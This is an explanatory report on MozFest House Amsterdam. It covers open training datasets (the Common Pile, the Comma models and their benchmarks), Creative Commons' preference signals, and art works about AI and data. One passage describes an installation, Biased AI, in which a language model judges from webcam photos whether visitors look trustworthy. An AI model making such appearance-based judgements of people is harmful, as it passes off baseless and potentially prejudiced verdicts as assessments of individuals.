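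EleutherAI's search for public domain books shows the work involved. Books published in the US between 1929 and the early 1960s lost their copyright if the owner did not renew it, but there is no reliable list of these books. EleutherAI has been comparing digitised copyright registrations with renewals, using a language model to extract details from messy records. The model was right about 96.6% of titles and 97.2% of registration numbers. Assuming that the two kinds of error are independent, EleutherAI estimated that about 380 of 424,059 books would wrongly appear to be free of copyright. That assumption seems optimistic, since one badly scanned form could spoil both entries. If the errors always coincided, the number would be close to 12,000. Even with a correct list, EleutherAI would still need to find usable copies. The first version of the Common Pile does not include these books as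 a separate collection.

The paper also proposes government help, including public funding, official certification of public domain works, and a "safe harbor" that would give builders time to correct licensing mistakes before they face legal consequences.

### Why opt-outs conflict with reproducibility

Baack and colleagues want builders to respect people who change their minds about being included in a dataset, and also want others to be able to reproduce it. It is hard to do both. Suppose one laboratory trains a model on a dataset and 10,000 authors then ask for their texts to be removed. If a second laboratory trains a different design on the reduced version and gets a better score, nobody can be sure whether the design or the change in data improved it. If the builder keeps the original online for comparison, the opt-outs have little effect. Deleting it would probably not stop copies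 from circulating, and other people could no longer check the first result.

The paper recommends documenting removals and encouraging developers to use the latest version, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. EleutherAI chose to keep the Common Pile stable and had no plans to change it after publication. This choice is easier to defend for openly licensed text because the owners have already allowed reuse.

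Opt-outs before collection avoid this conflict, but current tools mostly control who may visit a website, not what visitors may do with its contents. Many site owners who object to commercial AI therefore also block Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that academic researchers use. The convening's preferred remedy was a more precise signal that developers could read before collecting anything. Such signals have some legal weight in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable opt-outs under EU copyright law.

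### Can open data train a capable model?

After the convening, Mozilla accused the leading AI companies of spreading the idea that nobody can build a capable LLM without copyrighted text. Mozilla rejected this idea but had little evidence against it at the time. Baack and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet trained a model on open and public domain data at a meaningful scale.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the claim, with funding from the Mozilla Foundation and others. Their dataset, the Common Pile v0.1, has about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, parliamentary debates and wikis. Nearly two-thirds of it is computer code. After the team removed duplicates, poor scans and other unsuitable material, 1.8 terabytes remained. They used this to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts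 as it learns. They trained one on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion.

They compared both with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. In the table, MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, HellaSwag tests whether the model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval is a programming test with ten attempts per problem. The average covers all 11 tests in the paper.

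| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| **Comma v0.1-1T** | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| **Comma v0.1-2T** | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
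| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

On average, Comma performs about as well as its direct rivals. The paper's claim that the smaller training run beat comparable models on more than half the tests is slightly overstated. It is true for the three models in the main chart, but when StableLM and OpenLLaMA are included, Comma leads on five of the 11 tests.

Comma's strengths and weaknesses reflect what people publish under open licences. It does well on academic knowledge and code, and badly on everyday common sense. The Common Pile contains little of the personal blogs, hobby sites and sports writing that help with HellaSwag. The results of a smaller experiment fit this explanation. The team trained identical models on eight datasets, with 28 billion tokens for each. The model trained on the Common Pile mixture averaged 40.8, against 37.6 for Common Corpus, the best of the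 earlier open datasets, and 43.7 for FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages.

So open data is enough to train small models at the level of 2023, contrary to the claim that this was impossible. It may not be enough for the best current systems, mainly because there is too little of it. The filtered text comes to roughly 460 billion tokens, so the team had to repeat its better sources six times to reach 1 trillion. For the longer run, the team used the same mixture twice, with up to 16 passes over some sources, and it expects that a mixture designed for that length would do better. Qwen3 was trained on 18 times as many tokens as the longer Comma run and is far ahead on MMLU and programming. The supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but at this rate it will not reach tens of trillions of tokens soon.

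An open licence also does not settle the ethical question. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose one may never have thought about AI. Many open licences require credit to the author. This is easy to give when passing on a dataset, but tracing a model's answer back to the texts that influenced it is still a research problem.

Mozilla and EleutherAI ended their partnership with two toolkits, which they demonstrated in April 2025. One transcribes audio with open-source models on the developer's own computer. The other converts PDFs, Word files and web pages into a single plain format. The toolkits address a bottleneck that participants had complained about in Amsterdam, and are probably more useful to a small team than the seven principles.

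### Creative Commons and preference signals

Creative Commons licences let people share work on standard terms, such as requiring users to credit the author. They were poorly suited to the AI debate. Their conditions often do not apply to training, because some countries' laws allow it whatever the licence says. Some of the licences rule out commercial use, but none has a term specifically about AI training, so creators cannot use them to share work with human readers while refusing AI developers.

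Creative Commons consulted visitors about generative AI at the first Amsterdam House in June 2023. Ten weeks later, its chief executive published *Exploring Preference Signals for AI Training* (Stihler 2023), an early discussion of machine-readable statements of whether and how a work may be used to train AI. The Amsterdam consultation was one of many, so its influence on the idea cannot be isolated. Opinions within the Creative Commons community varied widely, and some artists were using generative tools themselves.

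At the 2024 festival, Brigitte Vézina of Creative Commons led the first session, on the morning of 12 June. According to MozFest's *AI and the Commons* (2024), participants at a Creative Commons summit had proposed seven principles for AI in October 2023. Creative Commons, Open Future and Karisma then ran a consultation, called an "Alignment Assembly", to find out how far the wider open movement agreed with them. Vézina planned to present the results and discuss how to put the principles into practice.

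That afternoon she ran a workshop with Anna Tumadóttir, by then the chief executive, who had attended the Dataset Convening the day before. MozFest's *How would you signal your preference about AI training over your content?* (2024) presents preference signals as a possible way to reconcile people who want their work used for training with those who do not. The facilitators asked how people should express a preference, what would influence their choice, and how a signal would work alongside a Creative Commons licence or a legal opt-out.

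Creative Commons launched a proposal called CC signals on 25 June 2025 (Green, 2025, *"CC signals" launch*). It offered a limited set of standard options that both people and machines could read, according to ETCentric's *Creative Commons Introduces New Licensing Platform for AI*. It aimed to get something in return for the use of shared work, on the theory that developers can ignore one person's preference more easily than a demand many people make in the same words.

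Creative Commons' *CC Signals* (2025) describes two pilots that existed by the end of the year. One, on Mozilla's dataset-sharing platform, was to test ways of making the signals partly enforceable in law. The other was with the RSL Collective, which is developing a standard for machine-readable licence terms. Creative Commons wanted that standard to let AI developers contribute to a community or shared resource as well as pay individual owners.

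Creative Commons dropped its original plan after the consultation that followed. People told the organisation that signals without enforcement would not change who holds power, and its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) accepts the criticism. Creative Commons had assumed that shared norms would influence developers, as they had influenced people who reuse photographs or articles. The weakness was visible from the start, since robots.txt, the file websites use to tell crawlers what to avoid, has depended on voluntary compliance for decades.

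Creative Commons also considered rewriting its licences and decided against it. The licences cover only copyright and related rights, and people rely on them to mean the same thing everywhere. Some members of its community regard any control over AI beyond copyright as a betrayal of openness, while others consider it essential. New tools let the organisation experiment without forcing either side to accept a changed licence.

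CC signals now covers legal and technical measures as well as preferences. *Creative Commons Signals*, an entry in an online tracker of data licences, lists the project as "in progress" and dates its latest plan to 13 May 2026. Three years after the first discussion in Amsterdam, Creative Commons was still consulting people about what the tool should do. Wikimedia advertised "early prototypes" and the ongoing consultation for a workshop at Wikimania 2026, the Wikipedia community's annual conference.

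### The Data Futures Lab showcase

Open datasets also need money, because builders cannot sell data they give away. The convening left this problem largely unsolved. The Data Futures Lab, a Mozilla programme that supports alternative ways of managing data, tried to address it by presenting projects to funders. Miguel Morachimo presented the Lab's showcase on the main stage on the last afternoon of the 2024 festival.

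It was the third of its kind, after one online in May 2023 and another at the House in Kenya that September. MozFest's *Data Future Labs Showcase* (2024) describes some of the lab's projects, chosen to show how people and communities in Europe could have more power over their data. The programme does not include the projects' names or the amount of funding sought.

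## Art, performance and games about AI

Mozilla used the creative programme to let visitors try out or act out what the panels discussed. Mozilla Foundation's *Art at MozFest* presents art as a complement to technical conversations about AI. For 2024, the foundation asked artists how their work could draw attention to technology's effects on communities and the planet. Some pieces made visitors take part in what the work criticised, while others had little to do with AI. As with the policy workshops, the surviving descriptions are better evidence of the pieces' purpose than of visitors' reactions.

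### The Ethical Dilemma Café

The Ethical Dilemma Cafe gave visitors drinks and snacks, such as smoothies and popcorn, in exchange for their personal data. Mozilla and the BBC's research department ran it, and it began at MozFest in London in 2014. A notice at the entrance warned visitors that by crossing an arbitrary boundary they gave all their data to the café and possibly to malicious third parties, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Ethical Dilemma Cafe in Manchester 2022*. The organisers deliberately made the wording obscure. Hours later, visitors' details appeared around the festival's halls, as Ian Forrester, one of the organisers, recalled in *Mozilla/BBC Ethical Dilemma Cafe Manchester* (2022).

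The team took over a working café in Manchester for two days in April 2022. Visitors scanned a QR code on a lanyard, logged into an app called "Coffee with Strings", answered a personal question and received a token to exchange at the till. Mozilla Foundation's *Ethical Dilemma Cafe kicks off community ethics in tech project* describes the café as a metaphor for the internet, where people give up their data to get the music, news and videos they want.

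At MozFest House in Amsterdam in 2023, a café offered visitors a first drink in exchange for a photo and a few personal details, which it would post publicly, and more drinks in exchange for more data. Mozilla Foundation's *Ethical Dilemma Cafe at MozFest House* explained these terms in advance and warned that the café would interpret what visitors' data revealed about them "in perpetuity". It also connected the exercise to AI, noting that a few seconds of recorded speech are enough to fake a phone call in which you ask your mother for the security code to your home.

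In 2024 the café offered ice pops, and MozFest asked how much data people would give away for one "in the Amsterdam sunshine". Mozilla's accounts of the event do not specify which data visitors had to provide. In *I will be at MozFest House Amsterdam 2024*, Forrester (2024) wrote that he would be on the team again and linked to the public GitHub page where the team had started planning.

The café teaches a simplified version of the problem. Its visitors could see the camera, knew what data they had to give for a drink, and could refuse. Online, a company may combine data from many services long after the user consented, so the 2014 version, with its unreadable notice, was closer to real life. Asking for progressively more data in 2023 was a good addition, because someone who has already posted a photo may not think much of adding one more fact. Mozilla does not seem to have published how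 many people refused, which would have been the most interesting result.

At the AI Intersections Databooth, a stall in the 2024 café, visitors could get a sticker by adding their names to Mozilla's public database of people working on AI and social justice.

Dataslip, an installation in the 2023 café, dealt with data that people give away without noticing. It printed a receipt itemising information from transport cards, supermarket loyalty cards, bank cards, smart watches and phone apps. The receipt was longer if companies had collected more data. At a workshop called "Data Degrowth", participants cleaned up the storage on their phones, using floppy disks and ideas that MozFest traces to the tidying expert Marie Kondo.

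### A family's Netflix recommendations

Julia Janssen's *Mapping the Oblivion*, shown in the 2024 café, was about what a company does with such data. According to SIDN's *Mapping the Oblivion reveals how technology influences our decisions*, she mapped the Netflix recommendations for herself, her father and her grandmother, who share an account. The three maps had the same background but different recommendations, and videos showed the family at home. PublicSpaces, a Dutch coalition that also featured the work at its conference, says that a person who opens Netflix sees about 5% of what is available, and that the system gives each title a 55% to 99% chance of pleasing them.

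A single system probably produced all three maps from different viewing histories, although Mozilla describes them as showing different recommendation algorithms. With a single system, nobody at Netflix would have had to choose what to recommend to grandmothers.

Nobody can browse a whole catalogue, so showing people 5% of it is not sinister in itself. Janssen is concerned about a life in which predictions determine most choices. When she showed the work at Dutch Design Week later that year, DDW asked in *Mapping the Oblivion* (2024) whether people would watch only films that were "over 64% to your liking". She told SIDN that she wanted people to ask questions about AI and data collection, and that she hoped to make works that "create a space for oblivion". Digital oblivion here means that nobody can find any information about you online. Comparing three relatives on one account can show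 that their recommendations differ, but not whether the system has changed what any of them likes.

Luna Maurer, a designer and performer, had a similar complaint about technology that runs too smoothly. She planned to appear with a yellow emoji face in a half-hour performance on the main stage, "Emojis don't have wrinkles", and argue for putting friction back into digital products.

### The Royal Shakespeare Company

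The Royal Shakespeare Company (RSC) gave its performance on the main stage on 12 June 2024 to audiences in the room and online. Sarah Ellis, who directs the company's digital work, presented it with her colleagues Ruthie Doyle and James Turnbull. The programme also lists the actor Maggie Bain, who played Cobweb in the RSC's 2021 online show *Dream*, according to MozFest's *Maggie Bain*.

The RSC's *Digital embodiment* explains the technique. An actor wears a motion-capture suit, and software applies the recorded movements in real time to a "MetaHuman", a lifelike digital character with a ready-made skeleton and a face that can be animated. A game engine displays the character in a virtual setting. The RSC wanted to know how to send live data from actors to several channels with little delay, and how to copy sets and objects digitally without spoiling the live experience.

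In Amsterdam the RSC asked what gets lost between the stage and the screen, and "How does AI decision-making impact performance in translation?" A standard digital skeleton has to stand in for a particular actor's body, and the motion-capture suit does not record everything an audience notices, such as a change in breathing. If an AI system fills the gaps, it makes choices that would otherwise belong to the actor or director. This interpretation of the question is not the RSC's own. The company's description of its technique covers motion capture and game engines but does not identify any decision made by AI, so the question may have been as much about future productions as about this one.

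Mozilla advertised the performance as unique to MozFest, but the RSC describes it as a demonstration that the company had already taken to SXSW and the Beyond Conference in 2022. The piece came out of several years of research, though the RSC may have adapted it for Amsterdam.

### Voices as training data

A workshop in the café the next day was about the voice. Wiebke Hutiri, Jonathan Chaim Reus, Sissel Marie Tonn and two other facilitators invited singers, researchers, data scientists, policymakers and anyone else interested in voices. The facilitators planned to start with each participant's relationship to their own voice and draw up a set of "vocal values". The group would then map how voices travel through communities, datasets and digital networks, and add what people wanted to happen along the way.

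The facilitators expected people whose interests partly conflicted. A singer might wonder whether a company was using their recordings to train an artificial voice, while a researcher might want more ethically sourced voice data. The preference signals that Creative Commons had discussed in the same room a day earlier only partly address these concerns, because they apply to works and a voice also identifies a person. A developer could respect the terms on every song a singer has released and still harm the singer by imitating their voice.

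An attendee from Stby took away an example from Indonesia of what AI developers can miss in spoken language. The national language has a word for tsunami, but one indigenous community instead has a song for when the water rises, and its lyrics tell people to go uphill. She concluded that this knowledge disappears when developers treat language as a collection of words. Better data could help, but someone must first recognise that the song is a warning. The facilitators of a workshop on Indonesian languages had collected openly accessible language data with communities in Bali, Sulawesi and Sumatra, and were developing AI systems to preserve their languages and ecological knowledge.

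### Games and acted-out futures

*Algorithms of Late-Capitalism*, a board game in the 2024 café, casts players as cyborgs in a society that the "Sentient Machine Cult" governs through rigid data structures and opaque algorithms. An article of the same name from KHK c:o/re, a research centre in Aachen where the designers also ran the game, describes how it works. The rules exclude the players and further marginalise them. Players can accept this and compete to conform to the cult's logic, or coordinate, introduce new rules and change what counts as winning. Part of the challenge is discovering the second option.

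Karla Zavala Barreda and Adriaan Odendaal developed the game in 2021 through workshops with participants from several countries. Odendaal told KHK c:o/re that it explores the benefits of collaboration rather than "market-driven competition". Zavala Barreda wanted people without technical training to have a say in the technology their cities adopt. The game favours its makers' conclusion because the cult's rules are bad for every player. In real disputes over algorithms, some people benefit from the existing rules and have reason to defend them.

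Synthetic Truths: Election Edition is a board game by the team behind the exhibition *fabricated*. Andy Sanchez and Muskan Jain planned a workshop in which small groups would decide how to use AI strategically in an election campaign, then compare their results and discuss the ethics. The workshop took place the day after the panel on election disinformation. Players who have gained from a dubious tactic in the game may understand its appeal better than people who have only heard a panel condemn it.

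*Survival of the Best Fit*, an online game about bias in AI, puts the player in charge of hiring at a company and shows how software can learn prejudice from past decisions. Alia ElKattan, who worked on the game, let participants play it alongside *The Algorithm*, an interactive explanation of how social media recommends content, and asked for feedback on the design of both. Mozilla had funded both projects. Another attendee from Stby linked to *The Algorithm* in her notes and concluded that young people need to learn how algorithms work even if they use social media heavily. Her response is a good sign for the project, though she is a design professional, not one of the young people she was writing about.

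Two other sessions asked visitors to perform. In "Future Histories", the artist Karen Palmer invited the main-stage audience to imagine themselves in the future and look back on how technology had transformed society. She used a "fishbowl", a format in which a few people talk in the middle and listeners can take their places. The exercise is meant to make people describe how a change came about, as well as say whether they would like it.

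The Eindhoven consultancy Summ()n proposed a workshop on AI as a neutral facilitator, for example in negotiations over making Dutch houses more sustainable. Participants would act out two scenarios in which someone misused the system, then look for safeguards. A third person from Stby listed this workshop first among his takeaways and said it was nice to think about AI with physical objects.

### Works that used AI and works about it

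The Mozilla Foundation's *Exploring Togetherness & Solidarity Through Art* (2024) describes 13 works at the second festival. Three seem to have run AI systems, and another four were about AI but did not depend on it.

| Work | Relation to AI | What visitors encountered |
|---|---|---|
| *Hot Air Generator*, Luka Jacke | Used it | News articles generated from the sound of a kettle |
| *Biased AI*, Jesse McCrosky | Used it | A verdict on whether they looked trustworthy |
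| *Mycelium Intelligence*, Jessica Jabre | Used it, according to the designer | Projections on fungus-based bricks that reacted to their hands |
| *Mapping the Oblivion*, Julia Janssen | About it | Maps of one family's Netflix recommendations |
| *Experimental Worldbuilding*, Eleanor Dare | About it | A game on the Roblox platform in which they responded to images as if they were a generative AI |
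| *Algorithms of Late-Capitalism*, Zavala Barreda and Odendaal | About it | A board game about rule by algorithm |
| *fabricated*, Andy Sanchez and Susannah Montgomery | About it | Games on AI in the news and on content moderation |

Jacke's piece passed the sound of boiling water through a chain of models. The first, designed to clean up recordings of speech, treated the bubbling as a voice. The second transcribed it. A large language model then wrote a news article from the transcript, in the spirit of a random *New York Times* headline. Jacke wanted to expose generative AI's tendency to "hallucinate", or produce believable falsehoods. The transcription is better evidence of this than the article, because the second model produced words when nobody had spoken, whereas the language model had been instructed to write an article.

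*Biased AI* took a visitor's picture with a webcam and asked a language model, playing a robot security guard, to judge whether the person looked trustworthy. A second screen displayed everyone's picture with the verdict. The question has no correct answer, so the piece showed that a model may answer a question it should reject. A single verdict doesn't prove bias against a group, but visitors could look for patterns in the row of faces. In exchange for the demonstration, visitors had their photos displayed publicly in the café.

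*Mycelium Intelligence* presented AI more sympathetically. Jabre describes a system in which AI analyses data about real fungal networks and uses it to influence the projections. She sees connection, cooperation and decentralisation in both fungi and AI. Decentralisation is an odd quality to attribute to AI, since a few companies run much of it from their own data centres.

The other six works in the article dealt with wider subjects. Anne Lee Steele's *Trace* was a globe that played the sounds of mining, manufacturing, shipping and recycling when visitors touched it. Krzysztof Wronski's *Protest Mushrooms* played sounds of resistance to passers-by, and Savena Surana and Arda Awais covered walls with a timeline of how technology makes Black people both excessively watched and overlooked. In a separate workshop, the artist Sunjoo Lee had visitors make batteries from mud and try to power a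 small radio transmitter.

The best-documented pieces from 2023 (the café, Dataslip and the phone clean-up) were about personal data. There was also an art gallery, and a British group ran a participatory talk show called Talkaoke in the garden. Some of its sessions were free to people without a festival ticket, according to The People Speak's *MozFest House Amsterdam x Talkaoke* (2023). The 2024 works covered far more subjects and included direct demonstrations of generative AI. The difference may be partly due to the records, because Mozilla published a full article on the art only for 2024.

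### Songs of the Living

Toshi Reagon, an American singer and composer, took part in both years. In 2023 she and members of her band held "sonic practices", singing sessions open to people with or without experience, and she led the closing circle in song. Mozilla Foundation's *Technology of the Living Intelligence of Voice Volition* presented these as a first step towards Songs of the Living, a larger community performance.

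That performance closed the 2024 festival. Anyone could join the choir at rehearsals from 8 to 10 June. On the evening of 13 June, the choir sang with Reagon, her band BIGLovely and local artists. The concert drew on *Parable of the Sower*, Octavia Butler's novel about a collapsing society, set in 2024. It was loosely connected to AI through the idea that living beings came before the machines they build and set the precedent for them. According to the Mozilla Foundation, everyone sang "Freedom!" in unison. The Stby attendee who had enjoyed the physical objects also praised the use of music at a technology conference, because it builds community "beyond the rational or opinion-level".
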